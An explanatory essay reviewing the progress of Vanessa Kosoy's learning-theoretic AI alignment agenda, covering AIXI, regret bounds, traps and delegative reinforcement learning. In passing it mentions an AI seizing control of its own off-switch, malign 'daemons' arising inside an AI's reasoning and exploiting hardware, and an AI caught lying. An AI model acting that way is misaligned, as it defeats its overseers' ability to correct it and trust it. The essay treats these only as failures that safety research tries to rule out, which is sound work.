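# What the learning-theoretic alignment agenda has achieved since 2019

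## What the agenda is and the ideas needed to judge it

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their users' actual goals. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018 and restated it in 2023. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan towards goals. She hopes to use this theory to specify an AI design and prove, under stated assumptions, that the design is aligned. The name comes from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs to make good predictions or choices.

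Kosoy came to the subject from the software industry. She told Will Petillo in a December 2023 interview that she took a bachelor's degree in mathematics, spent years working on computer-vision algorithms, had her own start-up, and became interested in AI risk after coming across papers on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk, later began to fund research she had been doing in her free time. According to *Vanessa Kosoy*, her profile at the alignment research training programme MATS, she now leads research at the small research group CORAL, directs AI research at the non-profit ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion, where her thesis and her alignment work are the same project.

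### Why a theory, and why a theory of agents

Kosoy's argument starts with the limits of trial and error. AI companies mostly fix bad behaviour after they see it. She grants that this will probably fix the faults of present language models eventually, and well enough for business. But it stops working when one failure can kill everyone, because nobody is left to try again. She also thinks measurements on existing systems aren't enough by themselves. A trend can hold for years and then break when systems grow or engineers change algorithms, and without a theory nobody knows at what point it will break. She compares AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without the physics, people would have only a correlation to argue over, and she thinks AI is in roughly that position.

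In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) uses cryptography to illustrate what a proof would add. A proof that a protocol is secure typically shows that anyone who broke it could also solve some other problem, such as factoring enormous numbers, that mathematicians have good reason to think infeasible. Someone could still read the message if one of the proof's assumptions is false, but people can inspect those assumptions. They can fail for banal reasons, such as a user picking a birthday as a password. Kosoy expects the same of AI, where specialists in physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology might have to check that the real system matches the model. She would also accept well-supported conjectures in place of some proofs, as cryptographers do.

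Many AI systems only classify or predict, but Kosoy focuses on agents because the catastrophes she fears come from systems that plan, and her remedy, an aligned AI able to protect people from unaligned ones, also plans. She argues more generally that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, while an AI with it will do things its designers cannot account for. Since only a small share of possible goals fit human values, that AI will probably pursue others. If this is right, every basic question about agency bears on alignment, including questions with no visible link to safety. The argument depends heavily on how ambitious the goal is, though, since someone who wanted only to make the next generation of chatbots safer could leave much about agency unexplained.

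Researchers would still have to apply a finished theory to the systems people build, and Kosoy told Petillo about three ways they might do it. They might develop a theory of deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI, and combine it with the theory of agents. They might use the theory of agents to design new algorithms that replace deep learning. Or they might reason by analogy, as engineers already do with deep Q-learning, a neural-network method for learning from rewards. Nobody can prove much about deep Q-learning, but it is based on a simpler method that mathematicians understand well.

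### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI begins with every computer program that could generate observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Each program is a guess about how the world works. A program $n$ bits long gets a starting weight of roughly $2^{-n}$, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

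Then the agent acts, observes and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Programs that predicted something else lose weight, and the others gain it. Suppose the observations so far are 010101. The programs "repeat 01 forever" and "print 010101, then zeros forever" both fit, but the second takes more bits to write, so it has less weight. At each step AIXI picks the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, averaging by weight over the programs that still fit the observations.

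No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it considers loop forever and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Putting a time limit on the programs typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, but not in any realistic time. AIXI would also not be safe if someone could run it. It is "perfect" only in the sense that it is very good at getting reward, and somebody would still have to supply a reward that captures what people want.

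AIXI may not be the right ideal. Solomonoff induction is the part of AIXI that only predicts. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, the paper that opens her current line of work, Kosoy (2026) calls it arguably the "gold standard" for prediction without specialist knowledge. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is more critical, both of the claim that it gives Occam's razor a foundation and of its use as an ideal for machine learning. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In its simplest form, the argument is that for any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that does the opposite of each prediction, so no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. The agenda consists largely of repairs to AIXI, so Kosoy can accept that AIXI has flaws, but she needs its ingredients, above all a preference for simple hypotheses, to be worth keeping.

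One of those repairs explains most of the agenda's mathematics. AIXI is optimal on average over its weighted collection of possible worlds, but people live in one world, and an agent that does well on average can still do terribly there. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees that hold in each possible world separately.

### Environments, policies and regret

Stating such a guarantee requires a few definitions. An *environment* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, based on everything the agent has done and seen so far. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on the same history. A *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that a learner is designed to handle. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but most theorems concern much smaller classes.

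The most common small class consists of *Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the world is always in one of a list of states, and the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Chess against an opponent who always answers a given position in the same way is close to this, because earlier moves don't affect what happens next except through the current position. When the list of states is short and the agent can always get from any state to any other, there are efficient learning algorithms with guarantees. These algorithms belong to mainstream computer science, and Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* refers newcomers to standard works such as a 2010 paper by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer.

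*Regret* is the reward a learner loses, over a stretch of time, compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. For a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $T$ rounds, with reward $r_t$ in round $t$,

$$\text{Regret}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The comparison puts the learner at a disadvantage, because the best policy $\pi'$ is tailored to an environment that the learner has to discover. A *regret bound* is a theorem that regret is at most some function $f(T)$ for every environment in the hypothesis class. If $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero and the learner approaches optimal behaviour.

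A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, illustrates this. Suppose one lever pays a dollar with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the player doesn't know which is which. Over 10,000 rounds, a player who knew would always pull the better lever and expect $6,000. A player who flips a coin each round expects $5,500, a regret of 500. A learner whose regret stays below $\sqrt{T}$ has a regret of less than $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, so it expects more than $5,900.

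| Rounds | Cap of $\sqrt{T}$ | Cap per round | Regret of the coin-flipper | Regret of always pulling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

At 100 rounds the cap is worthless, since even the worst possible player meets it. By a million rounds it forces the learner to play almost perfectly. (Real theorems multiply the square root by a constant, and a large constant postpones the point where the bound starts to bite.)

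Some regret is unavoidable, because finding the better lever means pulling the worse one. Suppose a learner tries each lever 50 times and then sticks with whichever paid more. The trial costs 5 dollars in expectation, but the learner picks the wrong lever about 16% of the time, so its total regret over 10,000 rounds is about 160. With 400 tries each, a wrong choice becomes rare and regret falls to about 42. That is below the cap of 100, but a regret bound has to hold for every pair of levers in the class. If the levers paid with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 instead, the same 400 pulls of the worse lever would cost 200 dollars. A good algorithm must therefore adjust how long it explores based on the payoffs it observes.

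In the example, a bad pull costs only a few cents, and the player can always switch. But many real mistakes are irreversible (Kosoy calls these traps), and the ordinary approach of trying everything fails when they are possible.

### What a theorem can show

Kosoy argues that researchers can study learning agents without experiments because algorithms are mathematical objects. People can find out what an algorithm does by proving theorems about it as well as by running it. Theorems also give outsiders a way to measure progress that essays about the nature of agency don't. Other mathematicians can check the proofs and see whether a new regret bound is lower than earlier ones, covers a wider hypothesis class, needs weaker assumptions, or comes with a faster algorithm.

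A regret bound can even be a safety guarantee if the reward is right. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside researcher's explainer, gives a deliberately silly example in which the AI's objective is not to kill anyone, so a guaranteed high score means that it will not kill too many people. Kosoy hopes to exclude stranger failures in the same indirect way. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly, so a proof that the AI scores well would rule that out. Its author is sceptical. He expects powerful AI to plan its own thinking, and suspects that the strange failures of such algorithms would have to be excluded before anyone could prove a regret bound for them. Kosoy replies that she makes no strong claim about how future algorithms work inside, and that a regret bound is worth demanding of them however they work. I think his worry still stands as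 a doubt about whether anyone can find the proof.

The plainer danger is that a theorem may be true but concern the wrong model. Kosoy acknowledged this problem in the agenda's own work in April 2026, when she wrote in her post on *Stringological sequence prediction I* that the gap between theory and practical algorithms was the most serious criticism of the LTA. She wrote that its models had until then been either toys, such as simple bandits and Markov decision processes with few states, or algorithms like AIXI that no computer could feasibly run.

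A theorem can also be complete without bringing the agenda much closer to its goal, so counting theorems can overstate progress. In *Ambiguous online learning*, Kosoy studied learners that may give several answers at once, and proved that every hypothesis class falls, up to logarithmic factors, under one of three kinds of mistake bound (a cap on the number of wrong predictions). She had hoped the framework would yield efficient algorithms for learning a complicated pattern piece by piece, but she says her attempts to get them "haven't produced much so far".

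So the verdicts below attach to targets. Each line of work gets one of five labels for each thing it set out to achieve:

- *Proved*: a published theorem establishes the target, under assumptions that the target allows.
- *Partly proved*: a theorem covers a special case, gives a weaker guarantee, or needs assumptions that the target was supposed to avoid.
- *Conjectured*: someone has said what should be true, or what design should work, and given reasons, but nobody has proved it.
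- *Refuted*: someone has found a counterexample or proved the target impossible as stated.
- *Not begun*: the problem has a name and perhaps a motivation, but no substantial result or developed proposal.

A refutation applies only to a claim as stated. The 2023 article *The learning-theoretic agenda* contained a conjecture about when an agent's behaviour determines its utility function, the mathematical description of what it wants. A reader asked in the comments whether one could change the utility function in situations the agent never enters without changing its best policy. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture "obviously false" and suggested repairs. The objection did not rule out the larger aim of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

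In 2019, Kosoy had a written programme, a long list of problems and a few results. The most developed result concerned delegative reinforcement learning, in which an AI may hand a decision to a human adviser. She proved a regret bound for it in environments with traps, assuming that the adviser avoids the traps and sometimes acts optimally. She also had a 2017 method for making forecasts in worlds too complicated for the agent to describe in full, and a sketch of how to extend it to choosing actions, which later developed into infra-Bayesianism. Efficient algorithms with strong guarantees existed only in narrow settings such as Markov decision processes with few states, and nobody had a tractable substitute for the Solomonoff prior.

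## The targets the agenda set itself

Kosoy's 2023 list of targets is more specific than her 2018 list and is better for measuring progress. The 2018 list still matters because it includes aims that are missing from the 2023 list.

### The 2018 list

In 2018 Kosoy split the work into four parts, the largest of which was a theory of learning by acting. She wanted a regret bound strong enough, and for a wide enough class of environments, that meeting it could define general intelligence. AIXI fell short in four ways. It has no protection against traps. It assumes that the world cannot tamper with its program, but someone could break into a robot's computer. Its hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so they exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. It also seemed to do badly on puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if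 it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller sum beside it.

The second part was value learning, or how an AI could work out what people want when they reason imperfectly and can be manipulated. Watching what people do isn't enough. For example, Kosoy described someone who turns down a $100 bet on a chess game against Kasparov. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell whether this person expected to lose, dislikes chess or doesn't want more money. She proposed letting the AI give advice and observe which advice people took, since people often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves.

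The third part dealt with "daemons", malign agents that arise inside an AI's own reasoning. Kosoy expected regret bounds to handle daemons that act through the AI's normal outputs. She suggested guarding against daemons that exploit the hardware by running the whole AI under a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The last part dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. She gave this part low priority from the start.

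She also said researchers should first ask how much data a learner needs, and only later how much computing time. She set two standards for computing time. A "weakly feasible" algorithm may take twice as long for every extra bit in the description of the true hypothesis, or about $10^{15}$ steps for a 50-bit hypothesis and $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit one. A "strongly feasible" algorithm's running time grows only as a power of the description's length. With cubic growth, the same two hypotheses would take 125,000 steps and a million.

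Her most distant goal in 2018 was a quantitative theory of risk, with estimates, within wide error margins, of the probability that a given AI would turn out misaligned. The 2023 list includes no such goal.

### The five problems of 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names five problems with AIXI and lists 18 research directions for attacking them.

| Problem | The trouble with AIXI | What Kosoy wants instead |
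|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational limits | No computer can run it | A preference for simple hypotheses that permits efficient learning and planning |
| 2. Guarantees for each environment | It does well on average over possible worlds | Regret bounds, or something like them, that hold in each world |
| 3. Values over unobserved things | It can value only what it observes | Goals about the world itself |
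| 4. The agent's privileged place | Its hypotheses describe its own stream of inputs | Hypotheses about the universe, with the agent as one part of it |
| 5. Recognising agents | It describes an ideal agent whose goal is given | A test of whether a system is an agent, and of what it wants |

One half of Problem 1 is to find a "frugal universal prior", Kosoy's term for a replacement for the Solomonoff prior. It should give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions and include models sophisticated enough for the real world. It should also let an agent find a nearly optimal plan for each hypothesis in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis and of the history so far. If there are no traps, an efficient learner should have a good regret bound. Ordinary Markov decision processes fall far short of these requirements because the standard algorithms slow down as the number of states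 grows, and a world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has $10^{100}$ states. The hypotheses must therefore exploit some structure in the world, such as parts that don't interact or processes that run at very different speeds.

The other half of Problem 1 is planning when traps are possible. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. It is still NP-hard when the agent is choosing between a few small worlds with no randomness.

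Problem 2 has four subproblems:

- *Traps.* Suppose action A leads to permanent success in one world and permanent failure in another, while action B does the reverse. No learner can do well in both.
- *Password games.* Some worlds are simple to describe and free of traps, yet take an astronomically long time to learn.
- *Nonrealizability.* An agent can usually only work with hypotheses simpler than itself, so the real world, which contains the agent, is not among them.
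- *Other agents.* Kosoy wants theorems about what happens when several learners meet. They might settle into one of the standard solutions of game theory, or they might cooperate where the standard theory predicts that they won't.

In a password game, an agent gets a reward only after typing the right password, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. If the password is 20 bits long, an agent that doesn't know it needs about half a million attempts on average, or roughly ten million keystrokes. An agent that knows the password needs only 20 keystrokes. Yet the description of this world is just the rules plus 20 bits, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a few dozen steps. With a 40-bit password, the description is only 20 bits longer, but the search takes about two million times as many keystrokes. Kosoy had hoped for a regret bound that grew modestly with the length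 of the description and the distance between states, and this example rules it out. She proposes treating the password as random and judging the learner only on the part of the world that has a pattern.

She also gives a reason to think that the guarantees in Problem 2 exist. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also design rockets. If an agent merely did well on average in its ancestral environment, there would be no reason to expect it to do well so far outside it.

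Problem 3 arises because people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. The obvious fix, letting the agent value each observation by the average state of the world it suggests, has two flaws. An average mixes many possible worlds, but the guarantees sought in Problem 2 are about one world at a time. Two agents with different senses would also have no common quantity to care about, so nobody could define what it means for their preferences to be aligned.

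Problem 4 concerns what a preference for simplicity should apply to. Physicists look for short equations about particles and fields, whereas AIXI looks for a short program that generates the inputs AIXI receives, which is like preferring the simplest equations for the colour of each point on a person's retina. Kosoy says she formulated this problem while thinking about Paul Christiano's scenario in which a learner comes to believe that it is in a simulation that someone built to manipulate it.

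Problem 5 is difficult because one can credit any system with the goal of doing exactly what it does, which would make even a rock a perfect agent. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued on similar grounds that nobody can infer goals from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees and proposes a score that rises when a goal explains why the behaviour is effective and falls when the goal is complicated to state, so a goal that merely restates the behaviour scores nothing.

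Kosoy explicitly excluded from the list the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. Critics often object that humans have no utility function, citing experiments in which people choose inconsistently. She answers that people who learn about such a mistake tend to change their behaviour, so the inconsistency looks more like a result of limited thinking time or noise than part of what they value. Her answer matters because the alignment method she hopes to build has to infer a person's utility function. If people have nothing close to one, the method would have no target even if all five problems were solved.

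### What changed between the lists

Several items from the 2018 list reappear in 2023 under new names. AIXI's inability to consider a world containing agents equal to itself became nonrealizability. The search for a theory of imperfectly rational people expanded into Problem 5. In 2018 Kosoy hoped to exploit separations of scale in time and space, and by 2023 she was looking for a "compositional language" that builds large hypotheses out of small ones. Problem 4 is harder to match, because both lists have a problem with "Cartesian" in its name but use the word differently. In 2018 it referred to the assumption that nothing can tamper with the agent's program, which Kosoy linked to traps, and in 2023 it referred to the agent's point of view being built into its hypotheses.

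Newcomb's problem and its relatives dropped off the list of problems because Kosoy now counted a way to represent them within infra-Bayesianism, her theory of agents with imprecise beliefs, among the agenda's results. The encrypted AI and the scheme in which an AI learns by advising people were simply dropped. Delegative reinforcement learning, the most developed result of 2019, was not among the 18 directions. Self-improvement was no longer listed separately, though Kosoy hopes to get a form of it from "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs of their choice and learn from the results.

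Computational efficiency moved further up the agenda than any other target. In 2018, finding efficient algorithms for the full range of hypotheses was left until last, but in 2023 it was part of Problem 1. This change makes the agenda harder to complete, but it also makes success more meaningful, because a guarantee can only protect people if the algorithm it covers is practical to run.

Deep learning theory remained a low priority. Kosoy thinks it plausible that today's neural networks, including transformers, already learn with something like the frugal prior she is looking for, in which case a rigorous theory of them would be another way to find it. She does not pursue this because academic researchers already work on it and because a breakthrough might make AI more powerful as well as better understood. She gave much the same reasons in 2018. She would still welcome alignment researchers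 who are especially well placed to do the work, provided they are disciplined enough to keep dangerous results to themselves.

Her reasons make sense for a small group choosing what to study. But if neural networks do contain the answer, the group is looking for it without examining the only known examples. The group also depends on outsiders for the theory that would connect its theorems to the AI systems companies build.

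### The plan from theory to a working AI

The 2023 article also sets out a sequence of work, assuming that the right way to align an AI is Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's goals and pursues them better than the user could.

1. Develop the foundations until there are "fairly good solutions" to the five problems, and to any others that turn up on the way.
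2. Turn the alignment method from an informal model into a toy model, and then into a semi-realistic one.
3. Answer the questions that mathematics can't, for example about human psychology or physics. Some of this can happen alongside the second step.
4. Build the AI.

In April 2023, Kosoy placed the agenda's second step, the alignment method, at the informal stage: mathematical ideas had inspired it, but nobody had made it fully rigorous. The next stage, a toy model, would be rigorous but rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. The first version might require only that the agent be computable, and later ones would require more and more efficiency. The third stage, a semi-realistic model, would still be far from a product, because it need only be something people could conceivably build in a utopia where all other AI progress had stopped and they had 100 years to get the system working.

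The last step could take many forms. At one extreme, engineers would run an algorithm with proven guarantees and formally verify the production code. At the other, they would run something only loosely based on the theory and use the theory to argue that the differences don't matter.

The agenda's final target is a theorem that the AI approximately maximises its user's utility function, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI could still know more than its user, as people want, because it would start from those beliefs and then update on more evidence than the user sees, which would give better results. Kosoy did not make corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, a separate target. She doubts that the concept is natural enough to formalise, though she thinks weak versions might be feasible.

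She gave the alignment method lower priority than the foundations until the foundations were much more advanced. She said the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this method, because the theory could help to analyse other methods, such as training AIs by having them debate each other. A fatal flaw in Physicalist Superimitation would therefore not refute the agenda, but it would remove the agenda's only worked-out route from theorems to an aligned AI.

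The foundational problems also depend on each other. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that a short program can be a very powerful optimiser given enough time. Kosoy's proposed measure of agency could give such a program a low score, because it caps the score according to the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. She replied that she knew this and regarded the measure as a toy. A realistic version would have to account for computing time, ideally by using the frugal prior. So a full answer to Problem 5 probably requires solving Problem 1 first.

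### Kosoy's own verdicts

In April 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress had been "pretty good so far" for the hours people had put in, and said that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour. But most of the work still lay ahead. She did not estimate what share of the work was complete or how likely the agenda was to succeed.

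Progress per hour is a reasonable way to judge whether a programme deserves more people, but a poor guide to when it will finish, since a handful of researchers can work very efficiently and still be decades away. Kosoy's solution was to recruit more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had recently argued that alignment researchers don't "stack": adding people to somebody else's programme barely speeds it up. Kosoy thought the LTA was an exception because it had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel.

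Kosoy's next statement, in May 2024, concerned one part of the agenda. She posted her master's thesis, on learning when probabilities are imprecise, and saw part of its value in "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach". This is a modest claim for a theory already several years old, and probably an accurate one.

LessWrong holds an annual vote on which older posts have held up. For the 2023 Review, whose results came out in February 2025, she wrote a self-review that covered the agenda as a whole. She listed four new publications, two of them by people she was mentoring, and reported a proposed solution to what had been "by far the biggest issue" with infra-Bayesian physicalism, her answer to Problem 4. Her favourite approach to groups of agents was newer than her 2023 article. She had interesting preliminary results on the frugal prior, but the problem was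 "still very much open". Despite the recruiting, she still had more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to work on them.

In April 2026 Kosoy announced the first of at least three planned papers on efficient sequence prediction. She called the series the "first major in-road" in compositional learning, the part of the agenda aimed at finding a frugal prior. She had written down requirements for such a prior about eight years earlier, in 2018.

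These judgements come from the person most invested in the programme, but they don't read as promotional. The optimistic ones are about whether the approach is sound, and she is consistently frank about how much work remains.

### How checkable the targets are

Some of the 18 directions contain questions that a proof would settle. Planning with traps is NP-hard, and Kosoy asks whether it is no harder than that or belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder. Another direction starts from a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the computable part of a sequence even when the rest is uncomputable. Kosoy asks whether the same result holds when the predictable part is itself partly random.

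Other targets are only partly precise. One conjecture starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating, but each is always tempted to betray the other. If both players respond perfectly to each other, constant betrayal is stable, and so is tit-for-tat, where each player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. But if the players choose a little noisily, they use a nearly optimal strategy almost as often as the best one. Against a constant betrayer, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so players will use it fairly often. Once they do, it earns far more than constant betrayal, which stops being stable. Kosoy conjectures that something similar happens in every repeated game between players with finite memory. The statement leaves open whether to limit the size of the memory and whether to include games whose state changes from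 round to round, and someone has to settle both questions before anyone can prove the conjecture.

The targets were precise enough that readers could find errors in the comments, both Kosoy's and their own, without sharing her views on AI. After the first objection to her conjecture about inferring an agent's utility function, a reader built two utility functions that differ in the way the conjecture forbids, although always repeating one action is the best policy for both. Another reader proposed a counterexample to her remark that computable utility functions are automatically continuous. Kosoy showed that the counterexample was not computable, and the reader agreed and worked out a proof of her claim.

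In later notes in the article, Kosoy marked one target in infra-Bayesian learning as exceeded and said she had found examples that settled a question about how an agent can describe the world. She also noted that outside researchers had already made significant progress on another target without her knowing, and that yet another concerned a model that was already in the literature under a different name.

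The large targets are much harder to check. The agenda requires a prior that permits fast learning and contains "sophisticated models applicable to the real world", but a theorem can establish only the first property. The first step of the plan ends when the solutions are "fairly good", and Kosoy doesn't say who decides that.

None of the directions has a deadline. The only date for the agenda as a whole is in the article's farewell, "See you all in 2028", which probably refers to the next status report, since the earlier versions came out in 2018 and 2023. Kosoy added a footnote to the farewell, "I hope...", which suggests she wasn't sure everyone would still be around by then.

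## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Kosoy developed delegative reinforcement learning to deal with traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which the agent makes a single irreversible choice in one of two environments. Action A is right in one environment and action B in the other.

Suppose the right action earns a dollar per round forever and the wrong one earns nothing. The learner must choose before it knows which environment it is in, and it cannot undo the choice later. If it picks A with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ dollars in the environment where A is right and $pT$ in the other. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so the worst-case loss per round never falls below half a dollar. A hypothesis class that contains both environments, as AIXI's does, therefore cannot have a useful regret bound.

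Traps, like jumping off a cliff, are common outside such examples. Kosoy adds that dealing with other agents makes the problem worse because they have memories, so an AI that someone has caught lying cannot undo the mistake by asking them to forget it.

Most learning theorists avoid the problem in one of two ways, as Kosoy (2019) explained in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or judge the learner only against what is still possible. If the world is not reset, a learner that wrecks its spaceship on the first day can still count as performing perfectly afterward, because it is compared only with what could be done with the wreckage. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they come across, which is harmless in a video game but not in the applications Kosoy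 had in mind, such as surgery and rescue work.

### Why planning also becomes hard

An agent could aim for the best average performance over the environments it considers possible, rather than try to do well in every one. This goal still makes sense when there are traps. If the first environment in the example has a probability of 60%, the agent should choose A. But computing the best policy, or even a close approximation to it, is NP-hard in general.

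If an environment has no traps, an agent can find out which hypothesis is true and then plan for that one alone. When there are traps, it has to work out beforehand which experiments are worth the risk, and this depends on what it would know after each possible result. In an environment without randomness, an observation either contradicts a hypothesis or doesn't, so the agent's knowledge amounts to a list of the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. Three hypotheses allow at most eight such lists, but 50 allow about $10^{15}$. A computer can therefore handle two or three small hypotheses by brute force, but the hardness result means that probably no method stays fast as the number of hypotheses grows, even if every hypothesis is written out in full. The result doesn't settle whether a fast algorithm could find a decent plan rather than the best one.

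### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy gets around the impossibility by giving the agent an adviser. In each round the agent either acts or delegates, letting the adviser act in its place. After delegating, the agent sees what the adviser did and what happened next.

The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above a fixed $\epsilon$. An adviser can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. On a slot machine with several levers and no traps, someone who pulls levers at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegated to them would do just as badly. But the first condition allows no exceptions, and no human surgeon or pilot meets it.

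Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. This lets the agent learn about safety by watching. If the adviser sometimes takes an action under a given hypothesis, that action is safe under that hypothesis. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent starts with equal belief in every hypothesis and divides time into intervals of equal length.
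2. At the start of each interval it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action it checks all the hypotheses it has not discarded. If the adviser would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates.
4. After each round it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.
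5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates when there are none.

In the example with actions A and B, the agent might draw the first environment and want to take A. The adviser would never take A in the second environment, so the agent delegates. If the adviser takes A, the agent rules out the second environment and needs no more help.

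The agent cannot delegate forever, because it delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the adviser and the adviser's next action will help settle the disagreement. Kosoy proves that each delegation provides, on average, information at least proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. The agent starts with only $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

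The threshold lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis under which an action was fatal could keep the agent asking for help indefinitely. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to about $\eta N$, and then enter a trap. The theorem therefore guarantees that the expected loss, including the loss from traps, becomes small when the agent plans far enough ahead, but not that the agent avoids every trap.

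Kosoy measures how far ahead with a discount rate $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. A reward $n$ rounds away counts $\gamma^n$ times as much as one now, which gives the agent a planning horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. She scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\text{Regret}\le C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

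Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\bar{t}$ reflects how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ is a constant that she does not calculate. The last factor is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 rounds and 0.01 for a horizon of 100 million. The number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, which is 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer one, before multiplying by the other factors. The adviser therefore has to make a smaller share of the decisions as the horizon grows.

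The other factors are large, though. Even if $C$ is 1, the $N^6\ln N$ term alone makes the bound uninformative for 10 hypotheses until the horizon exceeds 2.3 million rounds. For 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed 4.6 trillion rounds. The agenda eventually requires agents that consider every hypothesis up to some length, and there are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits. The proof also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must choose the discount rate in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

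In *Entropic Regret I*, the first essay of a planned series, Kosoy tried to replace the number of hypotheses with the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, a measure of how uncertain they are. A thousand equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of about 10 bits, but if one of them has 99% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is only about 0.2 bits. An agent that strongly favours simple hypotheses could therefore have a much better bound. But the essay proves this only for environments without randomness or traps, and leaves delegation to later essays.

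### Two sketches for living with traps

In place of delegation, the 2023 article proposed other approaches to traps. None of them comes with a theorem yet.

One is the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent starts with a policy, or a set of actions, that it knows to be safe. Exploring within that set may teach it that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal still more. A robot that knows it can safely move around the ground floor might watch people use the stairs, conclude that the stairs are safe, and discover the next floor. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it can discover this way. This standard is lower than the best policy overall, and it rules out the example with A and B, where the agent has no safe action to start from.

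Kosoy acknowledges that an agent considering a rich set of hypotheses can never be completely sure that it is safe, because some of those hypotheses will always imply that an untested action is fatal. If the agent is allowed to take small risks, she expects any guarantee of optimal behaviour to be intractable. She suggests instead guaranteeing a minimum level of performance from the point when the agent's beliefs are close to beliefs under which it could discover safe actions step by step. Nobody has proved such a guarantee.

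The other proposal, *metacognitive agents*, addresses the difficulty of planning. Because these agents can run programs, they can learn about computations the same way they learn about the world. Running a program rarely does irreversible damage, so an agent can experiment freely with computations even when it cannot do so in the world. Kosoy argues that an agent that survives long enough can learn most of the relevant facts about computations and use them to plan almost optimally.

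Kosoy suggests starting from a known result about finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can ask what the machine outputs for a given input and whether a proposed description is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. The learner can answer the first question directly by running programs. She describes settings where it can effectively get an answer to the second, such as one where it predicts a program's output and then sees whether it was right. The open problem is to turn this into a method of planning.

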